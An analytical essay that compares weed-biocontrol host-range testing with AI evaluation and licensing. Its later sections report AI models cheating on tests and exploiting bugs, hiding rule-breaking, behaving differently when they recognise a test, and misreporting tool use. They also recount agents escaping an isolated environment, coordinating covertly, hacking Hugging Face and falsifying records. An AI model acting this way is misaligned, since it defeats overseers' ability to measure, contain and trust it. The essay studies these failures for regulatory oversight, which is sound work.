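Hinz and colleagues reviewed the whole history of weed biocontrol, combining a world catalogue of releases with records of non-target attack from earlier reviews, theses, unpublished reports and correspondence with researchers. They left out releases after 2008 because damage from those might not yet have appeared or been published. This left 457 biocontrol agents, most of them insects, and 1,517 releases. They counted releases of the same insect separately if the country, source or target weed differed.

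They counted attacks in the field on native plants and on useful ones, such as crops and garden plants. They left out damage seen only in experiments, and insects whose only victims were other invasive relatives of the target. On this definition 60 biocontrol agents (13.1%) had attacked a non-target, as a result of 122 releases (8.0%). The rates were lower for recent releases:

| | Until 1960 | 1991–2008 |
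|---|---|---|
| Biocontrol agents that attacked non-targets | 18.2% | 9.9% |
| Releases that led to non-target attack | 14.8% | 5.3% |
| Biocontrol agents that caused sustained attack | 12% | 1% |

The fall in the first row narrowly misses the usual standard of statistical significance, but the other two meet it. Hinz and colleagues can't say how much of the improvement came from better testing and how much from stricter regulation. Officials could have produced some of it just by refusing more insects.

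Sustained attack, in the last row, is the most serious kind. It means the insect can maintain a population on the non-target plant whether or not the weed is present. Spillover is attack on the weed's relatives that lasts only while the weed is there to support the insect. The mildest kind is collateral damage, in which a large population of insects strips its target and then feeds for a few days or weeks on unrelated nearby plants, where it can't breed.

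Some releases caused more than one kind of attack, so Hinz and colleagues divided the record into 132 cases. Of these, 58 were spillover, 43 were sustained, 19 were collateral damage, and the rest were unclear. Hinz and colleagues know of no spillover that has reduced a non-target plant's population, though there have been few studies of such effects.

The cases support Wapshere's method. In 76% of them, the nontarget plant belonged to the same family as the target. Most of the exceptions were collateral damage, and the others involved five insects with broad diets that were released against lantana between 1902 and 1960 after little or no testing.

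### How often the tests were wrong

Researchers had predicted, or could have predicted, 70 of the 132 cases (53%) from what they knew before the release. In 58 of the 62 unpredicted cases, nobody had tested the plant. Hinz and colleagues conclude that better test lists could have avoided more than 90% of the unpredicted cases. They assume that the tests would have given the right answer, which seems reasonable given how rarely a test wrongly cleared a plant.

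That happened in only four cases. One was the broom beetle, and another was the gorse moth *Cydia succedana*, partly because some of the released moths came from an untested population. A wasp released against an Australian wattle in South Africa briefly formed stunted galls on a related timber tree when the wasp was extremely abundant.

The fourth case was *Zygogramma bicolorata*, a leaf beetle released against parthenium in India. It didn't feed on sunflowers at all in the tests, but it ate their leaves in the field because parthenium pollen had blown onto them and stimulated it to feed. The feeding declined as the weed did, and sunflower yields didn't suffer. None of the four cases caused significant harm.

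Hinz and colleagues put false negatives at less than 1%. Four of 1,517 releases, or about 0.3%, led to this kind of surprise. That isn't the error rate of the tests, because many early releases followed no relevant tests and so could not have produced a false negative, however much damage the insects did. Dividing by the number of plants tested wouldn't give a reliable error rate either, because most of those plants were never in danger.

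The review allows only a crude estimate of the most useful figure, the share of vulnerable plants that the tests wrongly cleared. If researchers had tested the plant in all 70 predicted cases, they missed four out of 74, or about 5%. They probably hadn't tested it in every case, which would make the true share higher. But the count also leaves out attacks that would have come from insects officials rejected because of their test results, and including those would lower the share.

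### The thistle weevils

The worst damage came from insects that researchers had reason to suspect. *Rhinocyllus conicus*, a European weevil whose larvae eat thistle seeds, was one of the insects that harmed native American thistles. Before its release in the 1960s, field and literature surveys in Europe had found it on several genera of the thistle tribe. Yet researchers tested only one native North American species of *Cirsium*, the genus most at risk, and only to see whether adult weevils would feed on it. Nobody required tests on native plants, and land managers cared much more about pasture.

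*What Magnitude Are Observed Non-Target Impacts from Weed Biocontrol?* (Suckling and Sforza, 2014) rates the harm done by biocontrol agents on a five-step scale from minimal to massive. It rates the weevil's effect on the native thistle *Cirsium canescens* as major, citing evidence of local decline. Population models predict that the weevil will hasten the extinction of this species and of Pitcher's thistle.

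It's hard to blame host-range testing for a decision made with so little of it, but a second weevil, *Larinus carlinae*, is a bigger problem for the method. Canadian researchers tested it on five native thistles, concluded that attacks on native species were unlikely, and released it in 1990. It now attacks several native species, including Pitcher's thistle. Hinz and colleagues count this attack as predictable because the weevil used several genera of thistle in Europe. They acknowledge that researchers underestimated the extent of the damage in 21 of the 70 predicted cases, 19 of which involved thistle insects in North America. A stricter reviewer might count some of these as failures of testing.

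Known cases of serious harm are nonetheless rare. Of 512 biocontrol agents, Suckling and Sforza found 43 that affected non-target plants and only four that harmed whole plant populations. All the seriously affected plants were thistles or cacti in the same genus as the target. Researchers following Wapshere's method would test these plants first.

### Hosts and harms outside the family tree

A plant's relatedness to the target weed is a stand-in for the traits an insect responds to, and sometimes a poor one. In *Feeding intensity of insect herbivores is associated more closely with key metabolite profiles…*, Rapo, Schaffner and colleagues (2019) studied *Ceutorhynchus cardariae*, a weevil being considered for release against hoary cress, a weed in the cabbage family. They put weevils on the leaves of 13 species from that family for 48 hours and counted the feeding punctures. They also measured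 the plants' glucosinolates, the compounds that give mustard its bite, and used a gene to estimate how closely each plant was related to hoary cress.

The weevils made an average of 125 punctures on hoary cress and 47 on *Draba nemorosa*, a distant relative. They made only about three on *Lepidium crenatum*, which is in the same genus as hoary cress. Across all 13 plants, similarity in glucosinolates helped predict how much the weevils ate, but after the researchers accounted for the chemistry, relatedness did not.

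The study tested one weevil on a small number of plants, and the link with chemistry was fairly weak. All the plants came from one family, so the results don't suggest that the weevil would eat plants outside it. Rapo and colleagues say that choosing plants by relatedness is generally reliable and that host ranges like this one are rare. When researchers find one, they can add plants with similar chemistry to the test list.

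Genetics may eventually help identify specialists more directly. Kumaran and Raghu compared published data on plant-eating insects and found that specialist beetles and flies tend to have fewer smell receptors than generalists. They found no clear difference between specialist and generalist moths and butterflies. Genetic data for actual biocontrol agents are also scarce.

An insect that eats only its target can still do harm through the food web. In Montana, gall flies released against spotted knapweed became a winter food for deer mice. The extra food supported more mice, which also ate the seeds of native plants. The flies had kept to their host, so they would have passed even a perfect host-range test. Biocontrol agents that multiply without reducing the weed are the most likely to cause this kind of harm, because they remain abundant and other animals can keep eating them. This is a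 good reason to assess an insect's effectiveness, as well as its safety, before releasing it.

Hinz and colleagues left indirect effects out of their review because so few examples had been documented. Suckling and Sforza tried to assess them separately and found mostly weak evidence. The low rates of harm in both reviews therefore apply only to direct attacks on plants.

They also apply only to weed biocontrol. *Classical Biological Control of Invasive Legacy Crop Pests* (Hoddle, Warner and colleagues, 2014) explains that host-range tests for insects that attack other insects are newer and based on the tests for weeds. Choosing the test species is often harder, since a country may have thousands of native insects in the pest's family, most of them little studied.

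### Checking predictions in the field

Agents are monitored so little after release that many records of non-target attack began with a chance observation. Even in New Zealand, researchers have systematically surveyed only 33 of the 50 weed biocontrol agents released by 2008. Eight are known to attack non-targets, which is 16% of the 50 but 24% of the 33. The worldwide figure of 13.1% is probably too low for the same reason.

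Hinz and colleagues believe somebody would have noticed major damage to native plants, at least in the countries that use biocontrol most. This is plausible for a conspicuous plant such as a thistle, but less so for one that few people can identify.

A good follow-up study can show whether an insect reduces a plant's population, as well as whether it feeds on the plant. After Canada released a weevil against houndstongue in 1997, researchers spent three years monitoring sites where a native relative, *Hackelia micrantha*, grew with or without the weed. The weevil attacked the native plant, but the attacks didn't persist where houndstongue was absent. Population models then showed that the weevil was causing houndstongue populations to decline, but not those of the native plant.

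Field results like these are the main reason to trust host-range tests. Researchers use Wapshere's theory to choose which plants to test, and the tests are fairly standard, so Paynter could compare results for 23 insects. But neither the theory nor the standard methods would give much reason to trust the tests if nobody had checked plants in the field. The broom beetle's appearance on tree lucerne exposed a fault in choice tests, and Hinz and colleagues now recommend that researchers prefer no-choice tests. In New Zealand, where biologists have looked hardest, they have found more attacks on non-target plants than the world average, but Paynter found no serious attacks on native plants or crops among the insects he studied.

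## Why AI evaluation cannot yet do the work of host-range testing

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or tends to do. Developers run many of them before a major release, and government institutes and independent testers run their own. An official deciding whether to license an AI agent would therefore have plenty of results, but would find it harder to know what to conclude from them. Host-range tests let an official infer something about plants nobody tested, and the field record gives a fair idea of how often such inferences have been right.

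### Ordering tasks by human time

Wapshere's method of choosing test plants works because related plants usually have similar chemistry. The best-known ordering of AI tasks uses the time they take a skilled person. METR, a non-profit organization that tests AI models, hires specialists to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then gives an AI agent the same tasks and fits a curve to the results, which has roughly this form:

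chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)ᵇ)

Here *t* is the time the task takes a person, and *b* sets how steeply the agent's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The agent has a 50% chance of completing a task of length *h*, which METR calls its 50% time horizon. With a horizon of two hours and a *b* of 1, an agent would have an 80% chance of completing a half-hour task. The horizon measures task difficulty, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, and an agent that completes a two-hour task usually does so several times faster than a person.

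How long a task takes a person does not predict AI performance across different kinds of task. Testers therefore cannot try a few tasks of each length and predict the rest, as they could if task length worked like a family tree. In a note on the limitations of time horizons, METR (2026) reports that horizons are about as long for mathematics as for software, but 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which an agent has to operate a computer by sight. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in a real kitchen. OpenAI found that the pay for a freelance software job did not predict whether a model could do it, and the METR note does not explain why.

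Human completion time is an uneven measure of difficulty even within METR's own set of tasks. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between tasks that take humans two minutes and those that take 30. Extending an AI system's time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

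*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) comes closer to a theory of similarity. It provides 18 rubrics for the demands a task can make, such as logical reasoning or knowledge of natural science. Each task gets a profile of demands, and each model gets a matching profile of abilities. A separate program, the assessor, then predicts whether the model will succeed at a task it has never tried. Tasks that look quite different can have similar demand profiles, much as the hoary cress weevil fed on a distant relative of its host.

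*Scales++* (2025) uses 16 of these scales to choose a small set of test items that can stand in for a larger one, as a biologist's list of test plants is meant to do. The language model GPT-4o rates each item from 0 to 5 on every scale, which makes it practical to rate thousands of items.

The 2025 work on general scales claims high predictive power for individual tasks, including tasks from benchmarks that were new to the assessor. That would be an advance, but the scales predict whether an AI system will succeed at a task, and a licensing official also needs to predict how it will behave. For example, opening a payroll file takes the same abilities whether or not the user had the right to ask for it. Further scales could cover factors that might lead an AI agent to exceed its instructions, such as how ambiguous they are or how much a forbidden shortcut would help. Researchers would then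 have to show that those scales predicted misbehaviour on new tasks, as Paynter showed that his risk score predicted attacks in the field.

### What the benchmarks measure

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and is the closest thing in AI to a standard host-range test. Its value depends on construct validity, the psychologists' term for how well a score supports claims about what it is supposed to measure. This is seldom in doubt for insects, because if larvae grow into adults on a sunflower, the insect can develop on that sunflower. It is harder to establish for benchmarks of "reasoning" or "harmlessness" because those terms are harder to define.

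*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) used a team of 29 expert reviewers to examine 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Of the benchmark papers, 78% defined what they were measuring, but almost half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. About 12% took all their items from data that happened to be available, and another 27% took some.

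Convenient data can mislead. Bean and colleagues give the example of a no-calculator mathematics exam, where examiners choose numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A model's good score on it wouldn't predict how the model handles awkward numbers. Only 16% of the benchmark papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, and just over half offered evidence of construct validity. These conference papers date from 2024 or earlier, so newer benchmarks may be better.

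*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) examines 40 benchmarks published between April 2023 and March 2026, and tests twelve models on four of them to see whether the results agree. In one of the four, the user asks the agent to do something harmful. In two others, the agent finds malicious instructions in material it reads while working. The last gives the agent a target it can reach more easily by breaking a rule.

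Kendall's *W* measures agreement between rankings, from 0 for none to 1 for identical rankings. Li and colleagues got 0.10 for four benchmarks' rankings of twelve models, with a *p*-value of 0.94, meaning that unrelated rankings would agree at least this well 94% of the time. The study is small, and its result doesn't show that any of the benchmarks is faulty, since a model can be good at refusing a malicious user and bad at ignoring a malicious web page. But an official couldn't substitute one of these scores for the others, and nobody has a theory of how far each score generalizes.

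Many of the benchmarks also lack a positive control, which host-range tests routinely include. Weyl and colleagues put weevil eggs on the target weed as well as on sunflowers, which let them rule out sickly weevils as an explanation for the sunflower results. Of the 40 benchmarks, 24 measure only safety and don't check whether the agent can do useful work, so an agent that refused every request would score very well on them.

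An agent can also seem safe because it is incompetent. In one set of tests with realistic websites, attacks partly succeeded in up to 86% of cases, but the agents often could not finish what the attacker wanted. The researchers called this "security by incompetence", and it is a poor basis for a licence because the next model may be more competent.

No-choice tests tend to exaggerate the danger from an insect, but artificial conditions seem to make AI agents look safer than they are. Li and colleagues find that researchers record more unsafe behaviour in more realistic test environments. Only five of the 40 benchmarks use real tools in isolated containers or live systems. Thirty-four use simpler sandboxes, and one has a language model generate the tools' responses.

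### Models that outgrow the tests

A no-choice test can always measure the worst result, which is that every larva survives. AI testers keep needing harder tasks. Most of the tasks behind METR's original time horizons took people eight hours or less, and METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes even an enlarged set as "nearly saturated". Only five of the 228 tasks in that set were meant to take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*. In May 2026 METR added a notice to its website that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

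In June it published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same standard scaffold. Sol's time horizon depended almost entirely on what METR did with those runs:

| Treatment of the cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
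|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

The upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. METR (2026) considers none of these figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research, based on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) places the model below the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. Both judgements may well be right, but METR's own test did little to support them.

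The cheating might matter more to a licensing official than the time horizon. A model that uses forbidden methods to complete a test has exceeded its scope, and the official could count that as a test result. METR cautions, however, that the amount of cheating it observes can also depend on the scaffold's prompts and the exact wording of the tasks.

Time horizon estimates are uncertain even when the runs are honest. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), fitting other reasonable curves would lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) accounts for uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling rate changed by less than 10% in every version of that analysis, but a systematic error as large as the differences between people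 would shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The trend seems solid, which is mostly what forecasters need, but a regulator deciding about one model needs to know that model's horizon.

METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two that call for judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Such tasks are probably closer to real work, but a computer can't simply check the answers, so the results depend more on who scores them. METR's report on the update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), describes these capabilities as "getting harder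 to measure".

### What a thousand clean runs can establish

Suppose testers run an AI agent *n* times and see no failures. If the agent really fails on a fraction *p* of tasks and the runs are independent, the chance of a clean record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ −ln(0.05) ÷ *n* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

| Runs without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures per million tasks |
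|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 260,000 |
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 3 |

(For ten runs, 3 ÷ *n* is a little too high, so the table gives the exact figure.)

An agent that completes a thousand test runs without a failure could still fail up to about 3,000 times in a million tasks. It may be far safer than that, but the test can't show it.

If ten larvae all die on a plant, the upper bound on the survival rate there is still 26%. Biologists can accept a bound that loose because, judging by Paynter's threshold, an insect has to do fairly well on a plant before it becomes a threat there. A single run of an AI agent can delete a company's records, so the failure rate a regulator can tolerate may be thousands of times lower.

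AI testers do have a great advantage over biologists because, given enough money, they can run a model millions of times, and every run tests the same weights that customers will use. By checking that the files are identical, they can rule out an untested population like the one that surprised researchers with the gorse moth.

But repeating a test is useful only if each run adds new information. METR runs each task six times. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, its GPT-5 agent succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. So for most of these tasks, the later runs mainly confirmed the first.

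Statisticians can allow for this by estimating an effective number of runs. If testers repeat each task *m* times, and the results of the repeats have a correlation of ρ, then approximately:

effective runs = total runs ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ)

If 1,000 clean runs consist of 100 tasks repeated ten times each, and the correlation between repeats of a task is 0.5, they are equivalent to about 180 independent runs, and the upper bound rises from 0.3% to about 1.6%. If every repeat of a task gives the same result, they are equivalent to only 100, and the bound is 3%. METR's figures are about ability, and the correlation for misbehaviour could be different, but a model that misreads an instruction once will probably misread it again.

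Testing more tasks helps only if they resemble the tasks that people will later give the agent, because the 3 ÷ *n* bound applies to tasks drawn from the same pool as the test. Users will have new tools and word their instructions differently. Li and colleagues conclude that robustness, which includes behaving consistently when a situation changes slightly, "remains effectively unbenchmarked". Some users will also look for inputs that make the agent fail, whereas a weevil in a pasture doesn't encounter plants designed to attract it.

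Very rare failures are hard to measure, even when no one is trying to cause them. METR publishes time horizons for 50% and 80% success but not for 99%, which it says would require many more tasks, all very short. A 99% success rate would still allow 10,000 failures per million attempts.

### When the subject recognizes the test

Caged insects often behave unnaturally, but biologists can usually work out why and allow for it. A caged beetle behaves the same way whether or not it is being tested.

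An AI model may recognize that it is being tested and act differently as a result, which is known as evaluation awareness. In 2025 the testing organization Apollo Research and OpenAI trained OpenAI's o3 model not to take covert actions, such as hiding that it had broken a rule. Its rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% across a varied set of tests. But the model's written reasoning often showed that it recognized it was being tested, and the researchers found evidence that this recognition itself made covert actions less common. Some of the improvement might therefore disappear in ordinary use.

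In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues compared GPT-5.2's behaviour in real conversations with its behaviour in evaluations developers commonly use. They showed the records to a separate copy of the model and asked whether each was a test. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of the evaluation records as tests, but only 5.4% of the real conversations. It seems to have relied mostly on obvious clues, such as questions written like an exam.

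A model that can recognize a test when asked may not do so unprompted, so Williams and colleagues also looked for spontaneous signs of this recognition in GPT-5.2's reasoning. In 26.8% of tests for scheming, the model explicitly reasoned that someone was evaluating its alignment, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. It reasoned about how it was being overseen in 62% of the scheming tests and 76% of tests for exploiting a scoring system, compared with 0.12% of real conversations.

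METR also observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about the evaluation environment. METR was somewhat reassured that Sol misbehaved so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would notice worse tendencies too. It would be more worried if a future model misbehaved much less, since that model might have learned to avoid detection. This is a problem for a regulator, because an applicant would submit a clean result as evidence of safety. The International AI Safety Report 2026, an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, warns that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release.

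Regulators faced a similar problem when Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests and reduced emissions while they ran. Researchers discovered the difference by measuring emissions on the road. But engineers had written that software on purpose, and investigators could find it in the code. An AI model can learn during training to recognize tests without anyone intending it, and there may be no separate piece of the program to remove.

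### Forecasts checked after release

Williams and colleagues' main aim was to test models under conditions closer to real use. They take past conversations between users and an existing model, remove identifying details, and cut each one off after a user's message. The unreleased model writes the next reply. Automated graders search the replies for misbehaviour, and the researchers use the rates they find to forecast how often the model will misbehave after release. Once the model is released, they run the same graders on real conversations to see how accurate the forecasts were.

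They applied the method to about 1.3 million conversations from four releases of OpenAI's GPT-5 series. This is the closest AI counterpart to Paynter's comparison of laboratory scores with attacks in the field. Across 60 combinations of a release and a type of misbehaviour, forecast and actual rates were closely correlated (*r* = 0.91 on a logarithmic scale), and most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the actual rate.

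The method correctly predicted whether a problem would become more or less common in 12 of the 13 cases where the problem's rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. OpenAI's existing tests, which use prompts chosen because they had caused trouble before, were right in seven of the 13, about what chance would give. Those tests may still be useful for finding a model's worst behaviour, but they are a weak guide to its behaviour in ordinary use.

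For GPT-5.4, the simulation did about as well overall as a much simpler forecast, which assumed that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The simulation was more accurate in 11 of 20 categories, and in eight of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of 1.5 or more. It is therefore most useful when a new model behaves differently from the old one, which is also when a regulator would most need it.

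The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser to do sums but behaves as if it had searched for something. The researchers forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulated set-up and the real one. If the two had matched perfectly, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Better engineering could probably remove much of the error, just as biologists learned from the broom beetle to prefer no-choice tests.

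The simulation also largely avoids evaluation awareness. The separate copy of GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of the simulated conversations as tests, almost the same rate as for real ones. Evaluation awareness is therefore avoidable in AI testing, at least for a single reply in a chat.

AI agents that use tools are harder to simulate because their actions have consequences. An unreleased agent can't safely work on live systems, so something has to supply the responses those systems would have given. Williams and colleagues used another language model for this, and gave it the original record, a copy of the code from the time and examples of past tool responses. They tested this on about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees using Codex. A separate model, asked to pick the real record from each pair, chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, which is close to guessing. When the simulating model didn't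 have the extra material, the judging model chose the simulated record only 11.6% of the time.

These results concern realism, though. The forecasts that the researchers compared with behaviour after release covered ChatGPT, but not business customers, Codex or outside software built on OpenAI's models. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) presents the method as an addition to other safety tests. Williams and colleagues warn that their results shouldn't be taken as evidence that the method would still work after a sudden change in what models can do.

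Williams and colleagues point out that a catastrophic failure that happens once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million. The chance of seeing it would be about 10%. They suggest sampling risky situations more heavily and correcting for that afterwards. This requires some idea of which situations are risky, and a theory of similarity would help with that.

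Outsiders can copy the method to some extent. User conversations are private, so OpenAI tested whether independent researchers could use WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts from WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for recent private data, and correctly predicted, 64% of the time, which of two models would behave better. A regulator could use such forecasts as a rough check on a developer's figures.

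Tests of AI ability have had less checking of this kind, and the early results are poor. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data on internal AI use at OpenAI and Google to argue that forecasts based on METR's horizons greatly overstate the length of real research tasks that AI can do, because real work is messier than a benchmark. METR acknowledges that AI agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of running automatic checks. For a regulator worried about dangerous abilities, overstating ability is the safer error, as overstating host range is in a no-choice test. But if the regulator uses the same scores to estimate benefits, the error could make those benefits look larger than they are.

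### Inspection and safety cases

Developers can also read a model's written reasoning, measure the activity in its network as it works, and alter that activity to see what happens. In 2025 Anthropic suppressed internal patterns associated with recognizing a test in Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the model misbehaved more often in some tests. Host-range testing has no equivalent, because no one can suppress a beetle's awareness of its cage and observe the effect.

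These methods have their own weaknesses. Williams and colleagues' graders depend partly on the model's reasoning revealing its intentions, and future models may reason less legibly or learn to hide them. METR praised OpenAI for not training its models against their written reasoning, which reduces the pressure on them to conceal things. A regulator using this evidence would therefore also need to know how the developer trained the model.

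A developer could bring all this together in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. British regulators require safety cases for nuclear sites and offshore oil platforms. A safety case for an AI agent might argue that it lacks the ability to do a certain kind of harm, that safeguards would stop it if it tried, or that it isn't inclined to try. Test results, records of the agent's use inside the company, and inspection of the model could support each of these arguments. If the regulator doubted one piece of evidence, the others might still be enough.

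Biologists already consider an insect's record in its native range alongside laboratory results. South Africa weighed its nightshade beetles' harmless record there against worrying laboratory results on aubergine. A developer's internal use of a model could provide similar evidence, since employees often use a model before the public does. METR drew on this kind of evidence for GPT-5.6 Sol, including incidents that OpenAI had found by monitoring its staff's use of the model.

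The South African decision was convincing partly because farmers' experience with aubergines was independent of the laboratory tests. The evidence in an AI safety case may be less independent. If a model can tell when it is being tested, that could distort the tests of both its abilities and its inclinations. Much of the other evidence comes from the developer, who wants the licence. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement that gave OpenAI the right to review its report, and said that the public shouldn't treat such an evaluation as "robust formal oversight". Biocontrol applicants usually do their own testing too, but another laboratory can collect the same species and repeat the tests.

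### Which gaps time could close

Some of the gap is due to age. Host-range testing took many decades to reach its present form, whereas safety benchmarks for AI agents date from 2023 and can't be expected to have a comparable record. Developers can still define their terms better, test more realistic tasks and publish forecasts that others can check. Deployment simulation suggests that progress could be quick, because forecasts can be checked against real conversations within weeks, whereas it took twelve years for anyone to notice the broom beetle on tree lucerne.

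The lack of a theory of similarity between tasks may also be temporary. Tasks have no shared ancestry to order them, as plants do, but a model's responses to them all come from the same weights. Those responses therefore probably contain regularities, and the ability scales seem to capture some. Such regularities could be useful before anyone can explain them, since biologists began using relatedness as a guide before they knew which of a plant's chemicals a weevil was responding to.

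Rare failures are a problem in principle because, however good the tests become, a million clean runs can't show that a failure happens less than about three times in a million. They can show even that only if the runs are independent and representative. Evaluation awareness is also partly a problem in principle. Testers can make their simulations more realistic, but a more capable model may notice smaller differences, whereas an insect's ability to recognize a cage doesn't improve each year. When a model passes, testers may not know whether it recognized the test.

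Field records also stay relevant longer for insects than for AI models. Pakistan could rely on tests that Australia and South Africa had done on the same weevil species, whereas a record of how GPT-5.4 behaved in conversation is weaker evidence about a later model with new tools. AI evaluation could therefore soon be good enough to support a licence for uses where mistakes are fairly common, visible and easy to reverse, such as answering customers' questions from a handbook. For an AI agent that could do serious and permanent harm in a single run, a regulator would need another reason to believe the harm won't happen, such as a limit on what the agent can reach.

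## Containment before approval and the power to refuse

While biocontrol regulators decide whether to approve an insect's release, quarantine limits the harm it can do. A typical quarantine station has sealed windows, filtered air and more than one set of doors, and its staff sterilize plants and soil before throwing them out. Laws such as New Zealand's Hazardous Substances and New Organisms Act 1996 reinforce this by making it an offence to import, develop or release a new organism without approval. In New Zealand, researchers need one approval to bring a beetle into containment and another to release it.

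Both safeguards have sometimes failed. In 1995 a virus that kills rabbits escaped from a trial on Wardang Island, off South Australia, before the government had decided whether to release it, and it soon reached the mainland. Two years later New Zealand refused an application to import the same virus. Farmers smuggled it in and spread it anyway, and officials gave up on containing it. But these cases are famous partly because they are unusual, and a virus is easier to lose or hide than a colony of beetles.

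### Who applies, and how often

Officials can give each biocontrol application a good deal of attention. The 1,517 releases against weeds that Hinz and colleagues counted took place over about 145 years, or roughly ten a year worldwide. Releases against insect pests add to the total, but a regulator in one country may see only a few applications a year.

The applicants are also unusual because most classical biocontrol of weeds is done by public or non-profit research bodies, such as Landcare Research in New Zealand, CSIRO in Australia and the US Department of Agriculture's laboratories. They have little to sell, since a beetle that breeds and spreads unaided reaches every farmer free of charge. The companies that sell mites and parasitic wasps to growers do have a product, but their releases are mostly temporary.

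Researchers with no product to sell may still want a release to go ahead, because their grants and reputations depend on results. Public researchers released the thistle weevils, so the lack of a profit motive does not guarantee caution. But a public laboratory loses much less from a refusal than an AI developer would, because the developer may have spent huge sums on a model and have rivals about to release their own.

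Applications need not overwhelm an AI regulator if it licenses only the most advanced models. A few companies make these, and together they probably release dozens a year. Licensing every AI agent that people build on those models could overwhelm it.

### The July 2026 incidents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was measuring the hacking ability of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a highly capable research model kept for internal use. OpenAI had turned off some of the models' safeguards to see what they could do, and relied on an isolated test environment to keep them off the internet.

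According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the agents reached the internet on 8 July and compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July. OpenAI detected suspicious activity only on 19 July and connected it with the breach the next day. Much of the activity came from the research model, a prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so a licence required only for releases would not have applied to it.

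OpenAI let two staff members from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, investigate the agents' behaviour. Their report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), describes how about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack.

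Many of the agents had tasks that turned out to be impossible, and they looked for ways to fool the program that scored them. The investigators think the attack was mainly an attempt to find out how this program worked. The agents recognized that attacking Hugging Face was outside their tasks, but joined in anyway.

The investigators had six days at OpenAI and more than a thousand very long transcripts to read, so they left much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could also redact non-public information from their report. In roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, the agents had falsified small parts of the record. A regulator trying to learn what had happened inside a test environment would face the same problem, which doesn't arise in biological control because the beetles being tested don't alter the laboratory's records.

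Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. In May, agents gained unauthorized access to the internet during training. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about a hacking test, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. A week later the agents' activity disabled an internal service. OpenAI took the service offline, made repairs and resumed the tests on 7 July. Agents reached the internet again the next day. At a quarantine station, a containment breach like the one in May would have given staff good reason to use the emergency plan that ISPM 3 calls for.

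After OpenAI disclosed the breach, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July 2026, reported that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to the systems of three organizations in six of those runs. The earliest incidents dated from April. Anthropic wrote in its instructions that the models had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the company and an outside testing partner had left the connection open.

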